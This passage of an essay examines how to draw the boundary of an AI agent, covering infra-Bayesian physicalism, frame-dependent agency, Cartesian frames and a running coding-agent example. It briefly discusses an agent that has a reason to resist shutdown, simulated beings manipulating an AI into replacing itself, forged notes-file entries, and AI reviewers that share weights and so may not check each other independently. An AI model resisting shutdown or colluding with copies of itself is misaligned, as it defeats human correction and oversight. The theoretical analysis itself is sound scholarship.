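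From then on the AI expects whatever the beings decide to simulate. They could simulate a disaster that happens unless the AI replaces itself with a program of their choosing. By the time the AI finds out that the prediction was false, it has already replaced itself. This could work even if the beings don't exist, as long as the AI can figure out what they would want and the hypothesis that contains them is short. Kosoy admitted that this sounds absurd, but said it gets more convincing the more one thinks about it.

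Finally, a dualistic agent can't learn anything from the fact that it exists. The theory of evolution explains how humans came to exist, and people count that as evidence for it. They also use the theory to make predictions, such as that heavy use of antibiotics will produce resistant bacteria. A dualistic agent assumes its own existence in every hypothesis, so its existence can't count as evidence for any of them.

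### Physics and computation in one hypothesis

Kosoy and Appel propose deriving the bridge instead of including it in the hypothesis. Their agent describes the world from no particular point of view, then looks for itself in that description by asking where its own program is running. It therefore needs beliefs about programs as well as physics.

Let $\Phi$ be the set of possible physical histories of the universe. It can differ between hypotheses, so one may be about atoms and another about quantum fields. Let $\Gamma$ be a set of tables, each listing an output for every program the agent might care about. Only one table is correct, and the agent usually doesn't know which. A hypothesis is a joint belief over $\Gamma \times \Phi$ about the correct table and the actual history. For instance, if a computer is about to display the result of a long calculation, the agent may not know the result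 or what the screen will show, but still be sure that the two will match.

The agent's beliefs follow *infra-Bayesianism*, which Kosoy and Appel had developed earlier. The agent holds a set of probability distributions rather than a single one, and doesn't treat any of them as more likely than the others. It judges each plan by the worst expected result across the set. This suits an embedded agent, which can't store a complete model of the world but may still find a set that contains the truth.

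The *bridge transform* takes such a hypothesis and works out which programs the physical world is running:

$$\text{beliefs over } \Gamma \times \Phi \;\longrightarrow\; \text{beliefs over } \Gamma \times 2^{\Gamma} \times \Phi$$

The new item, $\alpha$, is the set of tables in $\Gamma$ that are consistent with the physical history. Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) illustrates this with multiplication. If every table in $\alpha$ lists 63 as the result of 7 × 9, then something in the universe has computed 7 × 9. If some tables list 16 and others 42, then nothing physical depends on the answer, so nobody has entered 7 × 9 into a working calculator or laid out 63 objects in a 7 by 9 grid.

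The transform tests whether a set $\alpha$ is possible by keeping the physical history fixed and replacing the correct table with each other table in $\alpha$. Every result must still be something that the original hypothesis allowed.

Suppose there is only one program, which outputs 0 or 1, and a lamp that lights up exactly when the output is 1. The lamp is on. If $\alpha$ contained both tables, we could switch the output to 0 and leave the lamp on, which the hypothesis rules out. So $\alpha$ contains only the table with output 1, and the program is running. If the lamp had nothing to do with the program, the hypothesis would allow the switch, and the program might not be running.

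In an intermediate case, the lamp is on with probability 0.9 if the output is 1 and 0.1 if it is 0. These two distributions overlap by 0.2. The probability that the program is not running is then at most 0.2, by a result that Kosoy and Appel prove.

This test doesn't work with ordinary probabilities. Suppose the lamp is irrelevant and the agent gives each output a probability of one half. If the program is not running, we may switch its output to 0 in every case without changing anything physical. But 0 then has a probability of one, while the agent's only distribution gives it one half, so the switch fails the test. The transform then implies that the program must be running, and the same would go for practically every program, whatever the physics. An infra-Bayesian agent avoids the problem by holding a set of distributions that includes every probability from zero to one for the output,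 so the switched version is already in the set.

### Finding the agent by its source code

The agent can now look for itself in a hypothesis because it knows its own source code, a program that takes a history of observations and actions and returns the next action. To find out whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent considers what its program would do if the input were a red room, such as raise its left hand or its right. Kosoy told Filan that if the physical world would look different depending on which hand the program raises, then the world is running the program on that input. A hypothesis that describes such a world therefore predicts that the agent will see a red room.

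The agent is therefore wherever its program makes a physical difference, and the hypothesis contains no boundary around it. It doesn't matter how many times the program runs on the same input, and Kosoy argued that counting copies makes no sense. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear how to count one computer that performs every step twice to catch errors.

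To choose a policy, the agent considers each candidate in turn, keeping only the possibilities in which its program follows that policy. It then compares the candidates by their worst expected results. This also avoids Emmy's division by zero. The agent's set of beliefs leaves its own choice open, so it can select the possibilities in which it does *B* without conditioning on an impossible event.

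Somebody could run the agent's program on a false history, so that the agent seems to remember things that never happened. If the agent had to plan for these cases too, it could never trust its memory enough to learn. Kosoy and Appel therefore have it choose its actions only for histories in which the world really ran every earlier step. They call this part of the definition tentative.

Their theory handles the earlier complaints fairly well. An exception for black pixels now needs a long physical description of the camera. A hypothesis that explains why the agent exists has an advantage, because the agent's choices make no difference in a world that doesn't run its program. Simulated worlds remain possible, but a short bridge no longer gives them an enormous advantage. Kosoy and Appel also prove that, under certain assumptions, a physicalist agent gets the same results as a dualistic one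 when agent and environment are cleanly divided.

### The monotonicity problem

In the 2021 theory, the agent can be certain that a program is running but never that a program is not running, because a more detailed description of the world might always reveal further computations. Kosoy gave Filan the example of unknown structures beneath the quantum fields that happen to encode a great many suffering people.

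This limits what the agent can want, because it judges every plan by the worst case. If it wants some program not to run, then in the worst case the program runs whatever the agent does, so the preference can't affect its choices. Its preferences must therefore be *monotonic*, meaning that running more programs can never make things worse.

Kosoy and Appel acknowledge that the consequences are odd. For an agent that cares only about its own experiences, death is always the worst outcome, so it has a reason to resist shutdown. In the simplest version, extra copies of the agent can never do harm, because only the best-off copy counts. An agent that cares about the world in general must regard the destruction of everything that matters as the worst outcome, though most people can imagine worlds they think would be worse than nothing.

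They suggest several responses. The most plausible, in their view, is that perfect physicalists, who give their own point of view no special place in the world, must have such preferences, but humans are not perfect physicalists. They also doubt that these preferences would do much practical harm, since an AI that has to choose between the end of everything and something worse has presumably gone wrong already. A year later Kosoy still considered monotonicity the strongest objection to the theory, and wrote that every known solution required "biting a strange philosophical bullet".

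In April 2025, Ogren published a solution using mathematics he credits to Kosoy. It replaces the original bridge transform, which he calls *liberal*, with a *conservative* one. The conservative version starts with those possibilities allowed by the liberal version in which the physics settles as few computations as it can, and adds only what consistency requires. An agent can now conclude that a program is not running. It can therefore want a program not to run, and a selfish agent can weigh its copies in many ways.

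A footnote describes a drawback of the conservative transform, which is that learning something can lead an agent to a possibility it had already ruled out. In its example, one program outputs 1 or 2, and the physical world has only one possible state. An agent that knows nothing about the output concludes that the program is definitely not running. If the agent then learns that the output is 1, it concludes that the program definitely is running, because in this theory no hypothesis can contain the result of a computation that nothing has carried out.

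Kosoy and Appel had already mentioned a similar fix in 2021. They warned that it would disrupt the way beliefs narrow as an agent learns more, and expected this to damage learning. So the choice is between an agent with strange preferences and an agent whose certainties can reverse when it learns something new. For an AI that people may need to shut down, the second seems preferable, but neither version comes with a proof that the agent would learn well. Ogren calls the missing link to learning theory the biggest gap in the subject. *Interpreting Quantum Mechanics in Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2024), which applies the 2021 version to physics, describes the framework as "still somewhat tentative".

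### Whether the cost has gone away

The November 2025 post *Does SI Disfavor Computationalism?* (SI is Solomonoff induction) raises a doubt about any theory that finds minds by looking for computations. The post is about consciousness, but its main step concerns the length of bridges. It divides a complete hypothesis into the physics, a bridge that gives the experience at any region of space and time, and a pointer to the observer's region. If the bridge maps a physical quantity, such as the electromagnetic field, directly to experience, it only has to specify that quantity. If it maps computations to experience, it has to specify how to find logic gates in the physics, machine code in the gates, and a program in the machine code, and each layer adds bits.

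The author is reluctant to accept the conclusion, and suspects there is a simple theory of when a physical object implements a computation. With such a theory, nobody would have to list the layers, but as far as the author knows, no one has found one. A commenter pointed out that physical bridges may also grow, because if a mind moved between several kinds of hardware, its bridge would need a separate entry for each.

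The bridge transform is a candidate for the missing theory, since it is a single definition that covers every program on every kind of hardware. But it is still hard to tell whether the transform saves any bits. A hypothesis has to describe how the physical world would differ if a program's output were different, and that description could be as long as the old bridge. When Filan asked how much work it takes to specify this connection between program and world, Kosoy answered that the agent starts by considering every possible connection and uses evidence to narrow them down. But Kosoy and Appel did not define a simplicity weighting for their hypotheses, and without one there is no way to count the bits each approach needs.

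Kosoy and Appel's agent is also given its own source code. They argue that AIXI wouldn't find the physicalist hypotheses by itself, even though it considers every computable hypothesis, because physicalist hypotheses refer to the agent's program and AIXI has no finite program. Kosoy later told Filan that some dualistic agents with access to a computer might still discover physicalism on their own.

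The coding agent does have a finite program, but that program includes billions of weights that the model normally can't read. Someone also has to decide what counts as the program. If it is the model alone, the notes file is part of what the model observes, so a forged line in it is an unusual observation that the agent can plan how to respond to. If the program also includes the harness and treats the notes as its memory, the forged line belongs to a history that never happened. Under Kosoy and Appel's rule, the agent would leave its response to that line out of its planning.

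## The boundary as a choice of description

An engineer can say that the coding agent's program includes the harness, or that it doesn't, without getting any fact about the machine wrong. Perhaps every question about where an agent ends is like this. On this view, people choose a boundary when they describe a system as an agent, and no boundary is more correct than the others.

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that any measurement of a system's agency must be relative to a *reference frame*, a set of prior choices that includes a boundary. Under their definition, adapted from the philosophers Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, a system has agency if it is an individual with a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has goals, and adjusts its actions to pursue them. They claim that each of these conditions depends on a choice. They call the argument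 purely philosophical and leave a mathematical definition of reference frames and a formal proof to later work.

### Four conditions and four choices

To illustrate the individuality condition, Abel and colleagues borrow an example from the physicist Niels Bohr. A person may use a stick to feel the way or simply carry it, and we could count the stick as part of the person or not. They conclude that nearly all agents have many plausible boundaries. That is hard to deny, but it may only mean that we can ask about several different things. A person weighs more with a coat than without one, and nobody concludes that weight depends on the observer. Abel and colleagues anticipate this objection and answer that the other three conditions depend on choices even after someone has fixed the boundary.

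A bird that flaps its wings is the source of its own movement, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball is not. To make this distinction precise, Abel and colleagues use a causal test from Kenton and colleagues. The test's results depend on which variables the model includes, so Abel and colleagues infer that the source of an action depends on an arbitrary choice. The test does not support a conclusion that strong, because a choice of variables can be wrong. Kenton and colleagues accepted two diagrams of the actor and critic but rejected a third as inaccurate.

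The argument about goals is the strongest of the four. Any system with outputs behaves *as if* it had some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) proves that for any system that responds deterministically to its inputs, there is an imagined environment and goal for which its behavior is the only optimal one. The proof works because we can always suppose the system believes that doing anything else would end its chance of success. So we can't distinguish an agent from a rock by finding a goal that fits its behavior, and we need some further principle to decide which goals are meaningful.

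Difficulties remain even without such contrived goals. Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, point out that wanting to win a tennis match is hard to distinguish from wanting to win it by a certain margin. They also imagine a mouse that, whichever way it turns, ends up in a black hole. Whether the mouse counts as pursuing the black hole depends on how the modeller represents its options. They conclude that goal-directedness is not an objective measure, and that a score for it only indicates how well a formal model fits a system.

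That conclusion considerably weakens the claim that the boundary is a choice of description, because the modeller doesn't decide how well a model fits. Experiments can also narrow the range of possible goals, for example by giving the tennis player a chance to win narrowly but safely. Abel and colleagues themselves say that behavior underdetermines reward only "without intervention".

A policy that never changes can still give different actions in different states. Abel and colleagues say we may call such a policy adaptive, because its output varies with its input, or not adaptive, because its rule stays the same. This looks more like two meanings of a word than a dependence on perspective. But someone who settles on one meaning still has a choice to make, as an attempt to avoid reference frames shows.

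Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2026) object in *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* that frame-dependence would make agency a property of perspective and not of the system. They propose a test based on how a system processes information. Class I systems react without memory, Class II systems have memory but apply a fixed rule, and Class III systems change their rule as a result of their own activity. Under this test, only Class III systems can be agents, though not all of them are.

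But their examples put on/off thermostats in Class I and "bang-bang" thermostats in Class II, even though bang-bang control means switching something fully on or off. The coding agent could go in Class II or Class III, depending on whether its context counts as memory or as part of the rule.

The premises are weaker than the conclusion that judgments of agency always depend on a frame. Abel and colleagues claim that *nearly all* agents have several boundaries, that two sets of variables disagree in *some* cases, and that *many* systems are adaptive in one frame and not in another. These premises support the claim that such judgments often depend on a frame. To show that they always do, one would also have to rule out systems that fail some condition in every reasonable frame, as the wall may.

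### Moving a step across the line

Jiang provides the best technical support for the thesis, examining how the mathematics of reinforcement learning changes when the boundary moves. Programs that learn to play video games often shrink the screen image before passing it to a neural network. We can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or part of the agent. The choice changes the *value function*, which gives the reward an agent can expect from each state.

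Jiang's smallest example has two states that occur equally often and only one possible action. The action earns 1 in state A and 0 in state B, but preprocessing makes the two states look identical. If the preprocessing belongs to the agent, the environment has two states, with values of 1 and 0. If it belongs to the environment, the agent receives a single state, with a value of

$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 0.5$$

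A harness that shortens test logs could cut the one line a coding agent needs to tell a good situation from a bad one.

The running system is the same in both descriptions, and the learning algorithm does the same thing. What changes is what theorists can promise about it. Suppose the learner can only predict 0.5. That is exactly right for the merged state, but wrong by 0.5 in both A and B, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A standard theorem guarantees that the learned policy will earn on average at least

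$$v^* - 2\sqrt{C(\epsilon + \epsilon_{\text{approx}})}$$

where $v^*$ is the best possible average reward, $C$ reflects how well the data cover the available actions, $\epsilon$ is the error due to limited data and imperfect fitting, and $\epsilon_{\text{approx}}$ is the mean squared error of the learner's best available prediction. Here $v^* = 0.5$, $C = 1$ and $\epsilon = 0$. With the preprocessing in the environment, the guarantee is 0.5. With it in the agent, the guarantee is $0.5 - 2\sqrt{0.25} = -0.5$, which is true but useless, since no reward is below zero. The policy earns 0.5 either way, because there is only one action.

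Jiang responds with an analysis that gives the same guarantee wherever the boundary is drawn. The standard theorem gives its full guarantee only if the learner can represent the correct value of every state, and the boundary determines what the states are. Jiang requires only that one of the available predictions match the actual rewards *on average* for each mix of situations and actions that the learner's candidate policies could produce. A further condition ensures that minimizing squared error will find that prediction. A constant prediction of 0.5 meets these requirements under both placements of the boundary, so the guarantee is 0.5 under both. Jiang then extends the analysis to fitted Q-iteration, an algorithm that learns from recorded data how to make sequences of decisions.

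Jiang doesn't recommend abandoning the older analyses, which are mathematically easier. Some procedures also depend on where the boundary is drawn. For example, a planner may rewind a game to try another move. If it restores the computer's entire memory, including the state of the random number generator, the same moves always lead to the same result. If it only replays the earlier screens and moves, chance events may turn out differently. He also proves that demonstrations from an expert who acts on the fuller information can be completely useless to a learner that sees less. Redrawing the boundary doesn't change what information each component physically receives.

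So Jiang's result supports a limited form of frame-dependence. Values and optimal policies change with the boundary, but the average reward that a given policy earns from the start does not.

### Agents and environments as tables

Cartesian frames are a way to write down many boundaries for the same world and compare them. Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, define a frame over a set of possible worlds $W$ as a triple

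$$C = (A, E, \cdot), \qquad \cdot : A \times E \to W$$

$A$ is the set of the agent's options and $E$ is the set of ways the environment could be. The dot is a function that takes one of each and returns a world. We can write this as a table with a row for each option, a column for each environment and a world in every cell.

Garrabrant (2020), in slides also titled *Cartesian Frames*, uses an agent that either carries an umbrella ($u$) or doesn't ($n$), while the weather is either rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). There are four worlds:

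$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline u & ur & us \\ n & nr & ns \end{array}$$

An agent *controls* a fact if it has one option that makes the fact true whatever the environment does and another that makes it false. This agent controls whether it has an umbrella, but not the weather. In this theory, an agent *observes* a fact if it can act on it. For any two options, the agent must have an option that matches the first if the fact is true and the second if it is false. This agent can't observe the weather. To do so, it would need two more rows, one for carrying the umbrella only in rain and one for carrying it only in sun.

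The same four worlds fit other tables. Swapping rows and columns makes the weather the agent, with rain and sun as its options, and puts the umbrella in the environment. We can also keep the weather as the environment but let the agent choose whether its umbrella *matches* the weather:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s \\ \hline \text{match} & ur & ns \\ \text{mismatch} & nr & us \end{array}$$

This agent controls whether it is suitably equipped, but not whether it has an umbrella. If the frame had four rows and one column, the agent would decide everything, including the weather, and if it had one row and four columns, the agent would decide nothing. *Introduction to Cartesian Frames*, Garrabrant's original post, describes a frame as a way of conceptually dividing up the world, not as one of the world's basic features. It also leaves open whether carrying the umbrella or matching it to the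 weather is the agent's more basic choice.

The theory does allow comparisons. A *morphism* from a frame $(A, E, \cdot)$ to a frame $(B, F, \star)$ is a pair of functions, $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and $h$ from $F$ to $E$, with

$$a \cdot h(f) = g(a) \star f$$

for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$. If there is a morphism, the second agent is at least as strong as the first. The agent that sees the weather is at least as strong as the original agent, and also at least as strong as the agent that chooses between matching and mismatching. But there is no morphism in either direction between those two.

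Frames can also describe agents that no list of physical parts would capture. In *Boundaries vs Frames*, Garrabrant contrasts two ways to pick out an agent. One divides the objects in the world into those inside and those outside. The other divides the possible states of the world into two factors that can vary independently, $S = A \times E$. Every division of objects gives a division of states, but the reverse is not true. A meme, an algorithm, or a coding agent whose calls run on different machines has no fixed set of atoms. Critch replied that he had never limited boundaries to physical objects, and Garrabrant agreed to use "boundary" for both kinds of division.

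The mathematics takes the agent's options as given, so we can't use it to determine which table describes a real agent. It allows us to treat the weather as the agent just as it allows us to treat the person with the umbrella as one. If nobody can in fact make it rain, the table with one column is a valid frame but describes no actual person.

### Whether the choice is arbitrary

The existence of several possible boundaries doesn't imply that they are all equally good, although Abel and colleagues repeatedly call the choice of frame "arbitrary". Some boundaries can be wrong even when several others are accurate.

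*To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (Tsiokos, 2026) gives a case where one description of an agent is mistaken. Tsiokos measures control by *empowerment*, the largest number of bits that a system's choice of actions can transmit to the future state of its surroundings. His measurements are all relative to a choice of what to observe and how far ahead to look. In one toy model, a fixed external schedule drives what happens. If a modeller treats the schedule as the system's own action, the system appears to have 1 bit of control, enough to choose between two futures. If the modeller correctly treats the schedule as part of the surroundings, the system has 0 bits. The model contains no agent that sets the schedule, so a defender of frame-dependence could not justify the first description by saying that it describes such an agent.

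The boundary can also depend on the agent without being arbitrary. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) says that the division between the variables inside a learner's causal model and those outside it is specific to each agent. The learner's environment includes other agents, and their environments include the learner. Similarly, what lies to someone's left depends on the person, but people can still be wrong about it.

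Another objection is that frames lead to an infinite regress. If a system needs an outside agent to draw its boundary, that agent needs another to draw its own, and so on. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) raises this problem and notes that a system that determines its own boundary would avoid a related regress about how actions begin, though the paper's model covers how actions begin, not how boundaries form. The regress seems avoidable even without self-determined boundaries, because a system could be an agent relative to a frame that nobody has adopted, just as an object has a definite speed relative to a passing train whether or not anyone on the train measures it.

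The choice of boundary also affects how large an exact model has to be, and the difference can be calculated. *World models of environment, agent and joint agent-environment systems* (Baltieri, Torresan and colleagues, 2026) compares the smallest exact models of an environment, an agent, and the two running together. In the paper's example, the environment contains a hidden coin. One action flips the coin again and the other leaves it alone, and after each action the agent gets a noisy reading of the coin.

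Suppose a reading is correct with probability 0.9. After one reading of heads, the probability of heads is 0.9. If the coin stays put and the next reading is also heads, the probability is $0.81/(0.81 + 0.01)$, or about 0.988, and each further reading of heads raises it. A model that covers every possible sequence of actions therefore needs infinitely many states, one for each degree of confidence. But the agent in the example never leaves the coin alone more than twice in a row. A model of this agent needs only finitely many states, and so does a model of the agent and the coin together.

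The joint model is smaller because it predicts only what this agent and this coin will do, not what would happen if another agent left the coin alone a hundred times. Baltieri and colleagues also build a finite model of the environment alone, by restricting it to the action sequences that this agent produces. Either finite model is better for predicting the running system, but someone who wants to replace the agent needs the infinite one.

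### Rules for choosing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett had already proposed usefulness as a standard. He says we can predict a system from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and desires, which he calls taking the *intentional stance*. In a passage about a chess computer, quoted in *Contextual emergence of intentionality* (2014), he says that doubts about whether the computer *really* has beliefs are misplaced, because an intentional system is just one whose behavior we can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Abel and colleagues suggest that predictive or explanatory power could become a rule for selecting frames, but they don't work one out.

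Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turn the intentional stance into a calculation. A *device* is a rule that maps inputs to outputs, while an *agent* is a goal together with a method for pursuing it. Each description gets a prior weight, in one version by length, as in AIXI. If the two categories start out equally likely, the probability that a system is an agent, given its behavior, is

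$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behavior}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

where $M_g$ is the probability of that behavior averaged over all the agent descriptions, and $M_d$ is the same for the devices. A falling stone is easier to describe by Newton's laws than by a wish to reach the ground, since the wish doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is on the borderline, because "if it's cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the target" are about equally simple. The policy network of the Go program AlphaGo only reacts to the board, but describing it as a device takes a huge list of numbers, while "it wants to win at Go" is very short.

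Orseau and colleagues tested the method on a triangle that moves around a small grid containing walls and four colored balloons. In the agent descriptions, the triangle heads for one of the balloons. The device descriptions use a fixed rule for how it responds to what is in front of it and its last move, and there are about $10^{14}$ such rules. The method classified some of the triangle's paths as those of a device and others as those of an agent.

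*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) questions whether behavior can separate agents from devices even in principle, since every deterministic system is optimal for some goal. The weighting by length seems to answer much of this. A goal of doing exactly these things in exactly this order takes about as many bits to state as the list of things itself, so it has no advantage over the device description. McGregor and colleagues also say that their framework lacks an important part of Dennett's idea, which is a way to tell which ascriptions of belief are more natural or useful. They suspect that the answer lies in limits on an agent's memory and reasoning.

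Compression still depends partly on the observer. Orseau and colleagues call their probability subjective because it depends on the prior weights. In a version that also penalizes long computations, they suggest doubling the length penalty on goals, because otherwise everything might look like an agent. More importantly for the boundary, they assume "a clearly identified system" with known inputs and outputs. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* acknowledges that a similar problem remains, which is how to pick out a candidate system from a universe in which everything interacts.

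We could apply the same calculation to the boundary itself, and choose the division into agent and environment that gives the shortest accurate description. The candidates would have to predict the same events. Otherwise the shortest description could be of a boundary around a single transistor, which wouldn't help us predict what the software does. The best boundary would then depend on which events we want to predict. Suppose the coding agent leaves the payments code alone because of a line in its notes file. A colleague predicting what it will do in this project tomorrow should treat the notes as part of the agent, while a company about to run the same weights in ten thousand other projects should leave the notes out. Either could check the choice by trying the other boundary and seeing whether the predictions got worse.

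## One coding agent under five accounts

At least five things could count as the coding agent, each with a different boundary:

- the weights alone
- one running instance, which is the calculation the weights perform on one job, including the intermediate results it keeps until the job ends
- the instance and its stored text, meaning the context window and the notes file
- all of that and its tools, such as the terminal and the harness
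- the model and its training process

The table shows which of these boundaries each account would allow. In the causal row, the entries for the weights and training come from Kenton and colleagues. The other entries are inferences from the definitions, and defenders of an account might dispute them. The view that the boundary is a choice of description can allow all five, so its row lists what each boundary would help someone predict.

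| Account | Weights | Running instance | With stored text | With tools | With training | What to measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov blanket | Only trivially | Yes | If little leaks in | If little leaks in | While training runs | Information that bypasses the input and output channels |
| Causal intervention | No | If it adapts during a job | If it adapts between jobs | Only tools it rewrites | Yes | Behavior after a change in what actions do |
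| Extended mind | As a part | Yes | If it relies on the notes | While they do its thinking | No | How the agent uses and trusts each store or tool |
| Bridge rule | Only where they run | Yes, but copies count as one | If the program includes it | If the program includes them | If the program is the learner | Which events depend on the program's output |
| Choice of description | Behavior across projects | The next reply | Behavior in this project | Effects on other machines | Results of retraining | How well each boundary predicts the chosen events |

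### Weights, instances and threads

The weights are frozen while the agent works, so nothing can leak into them and they trivially pass the blanket test. They fail the causal test for the same reason. Extended-mind theorists could treat them as the agent's long-term knowledge, which is only part of a mind. In Kosoy and Appel's theory, they count only where a computer is running them.

*Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) sets out Chalmers's other reasons for rejecting the model as the thing a user talks to. A model is an abstract function, it doesn't change during a conversation, and its behavior varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs and desires describes it. The hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may process one message in New York and the next in Texas, and each server handles many conversations at once. That leaves the *virtual instance*,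 which is the model running on one conversation, whatever hardware it uses. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* relays Chalmers's comparison of the virtual instance to an online shopping cart, which is real even though it runs on machines around the world.

A service may also switch models partway through a conversation. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes Chalmers, who identifies the user's partner with a *thread*, a series of instances in which each receives the conversation history from the one before. If the coding agent starts on a cheap model and a stronger one takes over, the virtual instance ends but the thread continues.

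The philosopher Jonathan Birch thinks nothing persists through the conversation except the transcript. He compares the chatbot to a clinic where the patient sees a different doctor each time. Even if each doctor passed a full transcript to the next, nobody would say the patient had been seeing the same doctor. Keeling and Street (2026), in *What's it like to be a chat?*, reply that two running copies of the same model, unlike two doctors, are exact functional duplicates. If the second doctor had all the first one's memories and dispositions, Birch's conclusion would be much less obvious.

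Beckmann and Butlin point to another link besides the transcript. As a model reads, it stores intermediate results for each token (a word or piece of a word) and looks them up when it processes later tokens. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model, the prediction at the 101st token draws on 64,000 such links to earlier tokens. Some of these links carry something like a plan. When researchers asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", a representation of "rabbit" was active before the model had written any of the new line.

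When a conversation moves to another server running the same model, the new server usually recomputes these results from the text almost exactly. A different model can't use them, so it has to form its own from the transcript and may plan a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that a conversation with two models probably contains two minds, whereas Chalmers would find one thread.

Part of this dispute is factual, and an engineer could test it by switching models halfway through a coding task and checking how much of the plan survived. More would probably survive than in the rhyme, because coding agents often write their plans down. But Chalmers could accept any result and still say the thread had continued, because he defines it by the handover of the history.

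Congdon suggests a harsher test, in which GPT-4o and Claude 3 Sonnet take turns producing single tokens. He hadn't tried it, but he expected the text to make sense, and he concludes that if threads exist at all, they exist at the level of single tokens. This conclusion seems premature, because coherent text would fit equally well with the view that the thread is whatever the shared text holds together.

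A running instance has a fairly clean Markov blanket, because what it learns about the job normally arrives as text. But researchers can make a model more sycophantic by adding a fixed quantity to its internal calculations. This changes no text, so it would be infiltration in Critch's sense.

### Notes and tools

The notes file can pass one account's test and fail another's. Suppose the agent fills the file with lessons and relies on them, but colleagues also edit it every hour. The causal and extended-mind accounts would both give good reason to include the file. The blanket account would give reason to leave it out, since so much information reaches it without passing through the agent's senses. Now suppose the file is a locked log that the agent writes and never rereads. A blanket could enclose it because no information enters from outside the agent, but the agent doesn't use the log to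 remember or adapt.

Most tools fail the causal test. A compiler, which turns source code into something a machine can run, works the same way whatever the consequences. But coding agents also write tools. If the agent would have written a different script had the company's servers worked differently, the script and the agent adapt together, like the thermostat and its designers. The extended-mind account divides tools by how the agent is using them. The terminal counts as part of the agent during an epistemic action, but not when the agent uses it to send finished work to a customer.

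Keeling and Street extend the boundary to include part of the user. They argue that the model and the user create a chatbot's character together, each continually predicting what the other will do. They compare this to two Dungeons & Dragons players bringing their characters to life by reacting to each other. The chatbot character's mind would then be spread across the user's brain and every model that takes part. This is more plausible for a long personal conversation than for a coding agent whose user types one sentence and then leaves.

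### Characters

None of the candidates in the table is a character, though users may recognize a character most easily. In *The Pando Problem*, Kulveit (2025) compares AI systems to Pando, a grove in Utah of around 47,000 genetically identical aspen trees growing from one root system. Each trunk can be considered an individual, since cutting it down leaves the others standing, but so can the whole grove. Kulveit finds a similar ambiguity in AI. One set of weights can support both a polite assistant and a sneaky one, and with enough data, developers could probably reproduce the polite one in a different model.

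If so, a character is not the same thing as any set of parts. *This Is So Claude!* (Loi, 2026) illustrates this with style. A reader may find a reply typical of Claude even if a human parodist wrote it, just as a listener may recognize David Gilmour's style in someone else's guitar solo. Loi argues that if such recognition proves reliable, it would be evidence that the character is real and predictable, but not of which entity has it. Several systems can have the same character, and a system can continue to exist after its character changes.

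Some evidence suggests that characters correspond to something inside models. In an experiment by Lu and colleagues that Beckmann and Butlin describe, three open models answered questions in 275 roles, and the researchers averaged each model's internal activity for each role. It took 4 directions to account for 70% of the variation between roles in one model and 19 in another. In all three, the main direction separated roles like teacher and librarian from roles like ghost and demon.

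Beckmann and Butlin therefore propose two further candidates: the stretch of a conversation during which the model keeps the same persona, and a persona across all of a model's conversations. Both require reasonably clear boundaries between personas, and a few main directions of variation don't guarantee that.

Kulveit is interested in this partly because some safety schemes have AIs check each other or compete, which assumes that they are separate players. To show how the assumption could fail, he suggests holding a toothpick in each hand and making the hands fence. A real fight is hard because whatever controls one hand knows too much about what controls the other. Suppose a second instance of the coding agent's model reviews its code. There are two agents if we count instances, but one if we count sets of weights. An engineer can find out whether the reviewer misses the same mistakes as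 the coding agent without settling how many agents there are.

### How models draw the line

Models can also take a view of their own boundaries. Douglas and colleagues (2026), as summarized by Loi, distinguish six coherent ways for an AI to think of itself: as its weights, an instance, a collective, a lineage of models, a character, or a system that includes its surrounding software. They tested whether models can adopt these boundaries and whether doing so affects the models' behavior. Loi points out that a boundary isn't necessarily correct because a model adopts it.

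A follow-up, *Incoherent AI identities can also be stable*, describes giving models self-contradictory identities in their standing instructions and then offering them coherent ones. Models could consistently prefer to keep the incoherent identity. The author found this unsurprising in earlier models, which often miss the contradiction, but a weaker version also appeared in GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6. So if the coding agent is asked whether its notes file is part of it, its answer may mostly reflect its instructions. The answer could still matter, because an agent that regards the file as part of itself might try harder to protect it.

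### Where the accounts part

Each account requires different knowledge to apply. An engineer with good records could estimate leaks without intervening in the system, but she would first have to choose which variables are inside. The causal test requires more access, because she has to change what the agent's actions do and give the agent a chance to notice. Extended-mind theorists need a core to add the notes to, and Kosoy and Appel's agent needs its own source code. Someone who treats the boundary as a choice of description has to say what she wants to predict.

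The accounts also differ on whether the boundary can move. Suppose somebody deletes the notes file on Friday. Three of the accounts describe the result differently, though all three fit the same behavior on Monday. If the agent relied on the file as Otto relied on his notebook, it has lost part of its mind. By the causal account, less of the system now adapts, and on Monday the agent may repeat mistakes it had learned to avoid. If the agent's program excludes the file, the agent is unchanged but has less to read.

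Most of the accounts allow several boundaries to be right at once. Blankets can be nested, and Kenton and colleagues accept both a coarse and a detailed diagram of the same learning system. The bridge hypothesis account is stricter, because two bridges that predict different observations can't both be right, even if both fit everything the agent has seen so far.

The accounts disagree most sharply about whether training is part of the agent. The causal account includes it because the account explains why the agent behaves as it does, and different rewards would have produced different weights. An extended-mind theorist can accept this and still leave training out, much as we don't count a person's old school as part of their mind, because the extended-mind account identifies what is doing the agent's thinking now.

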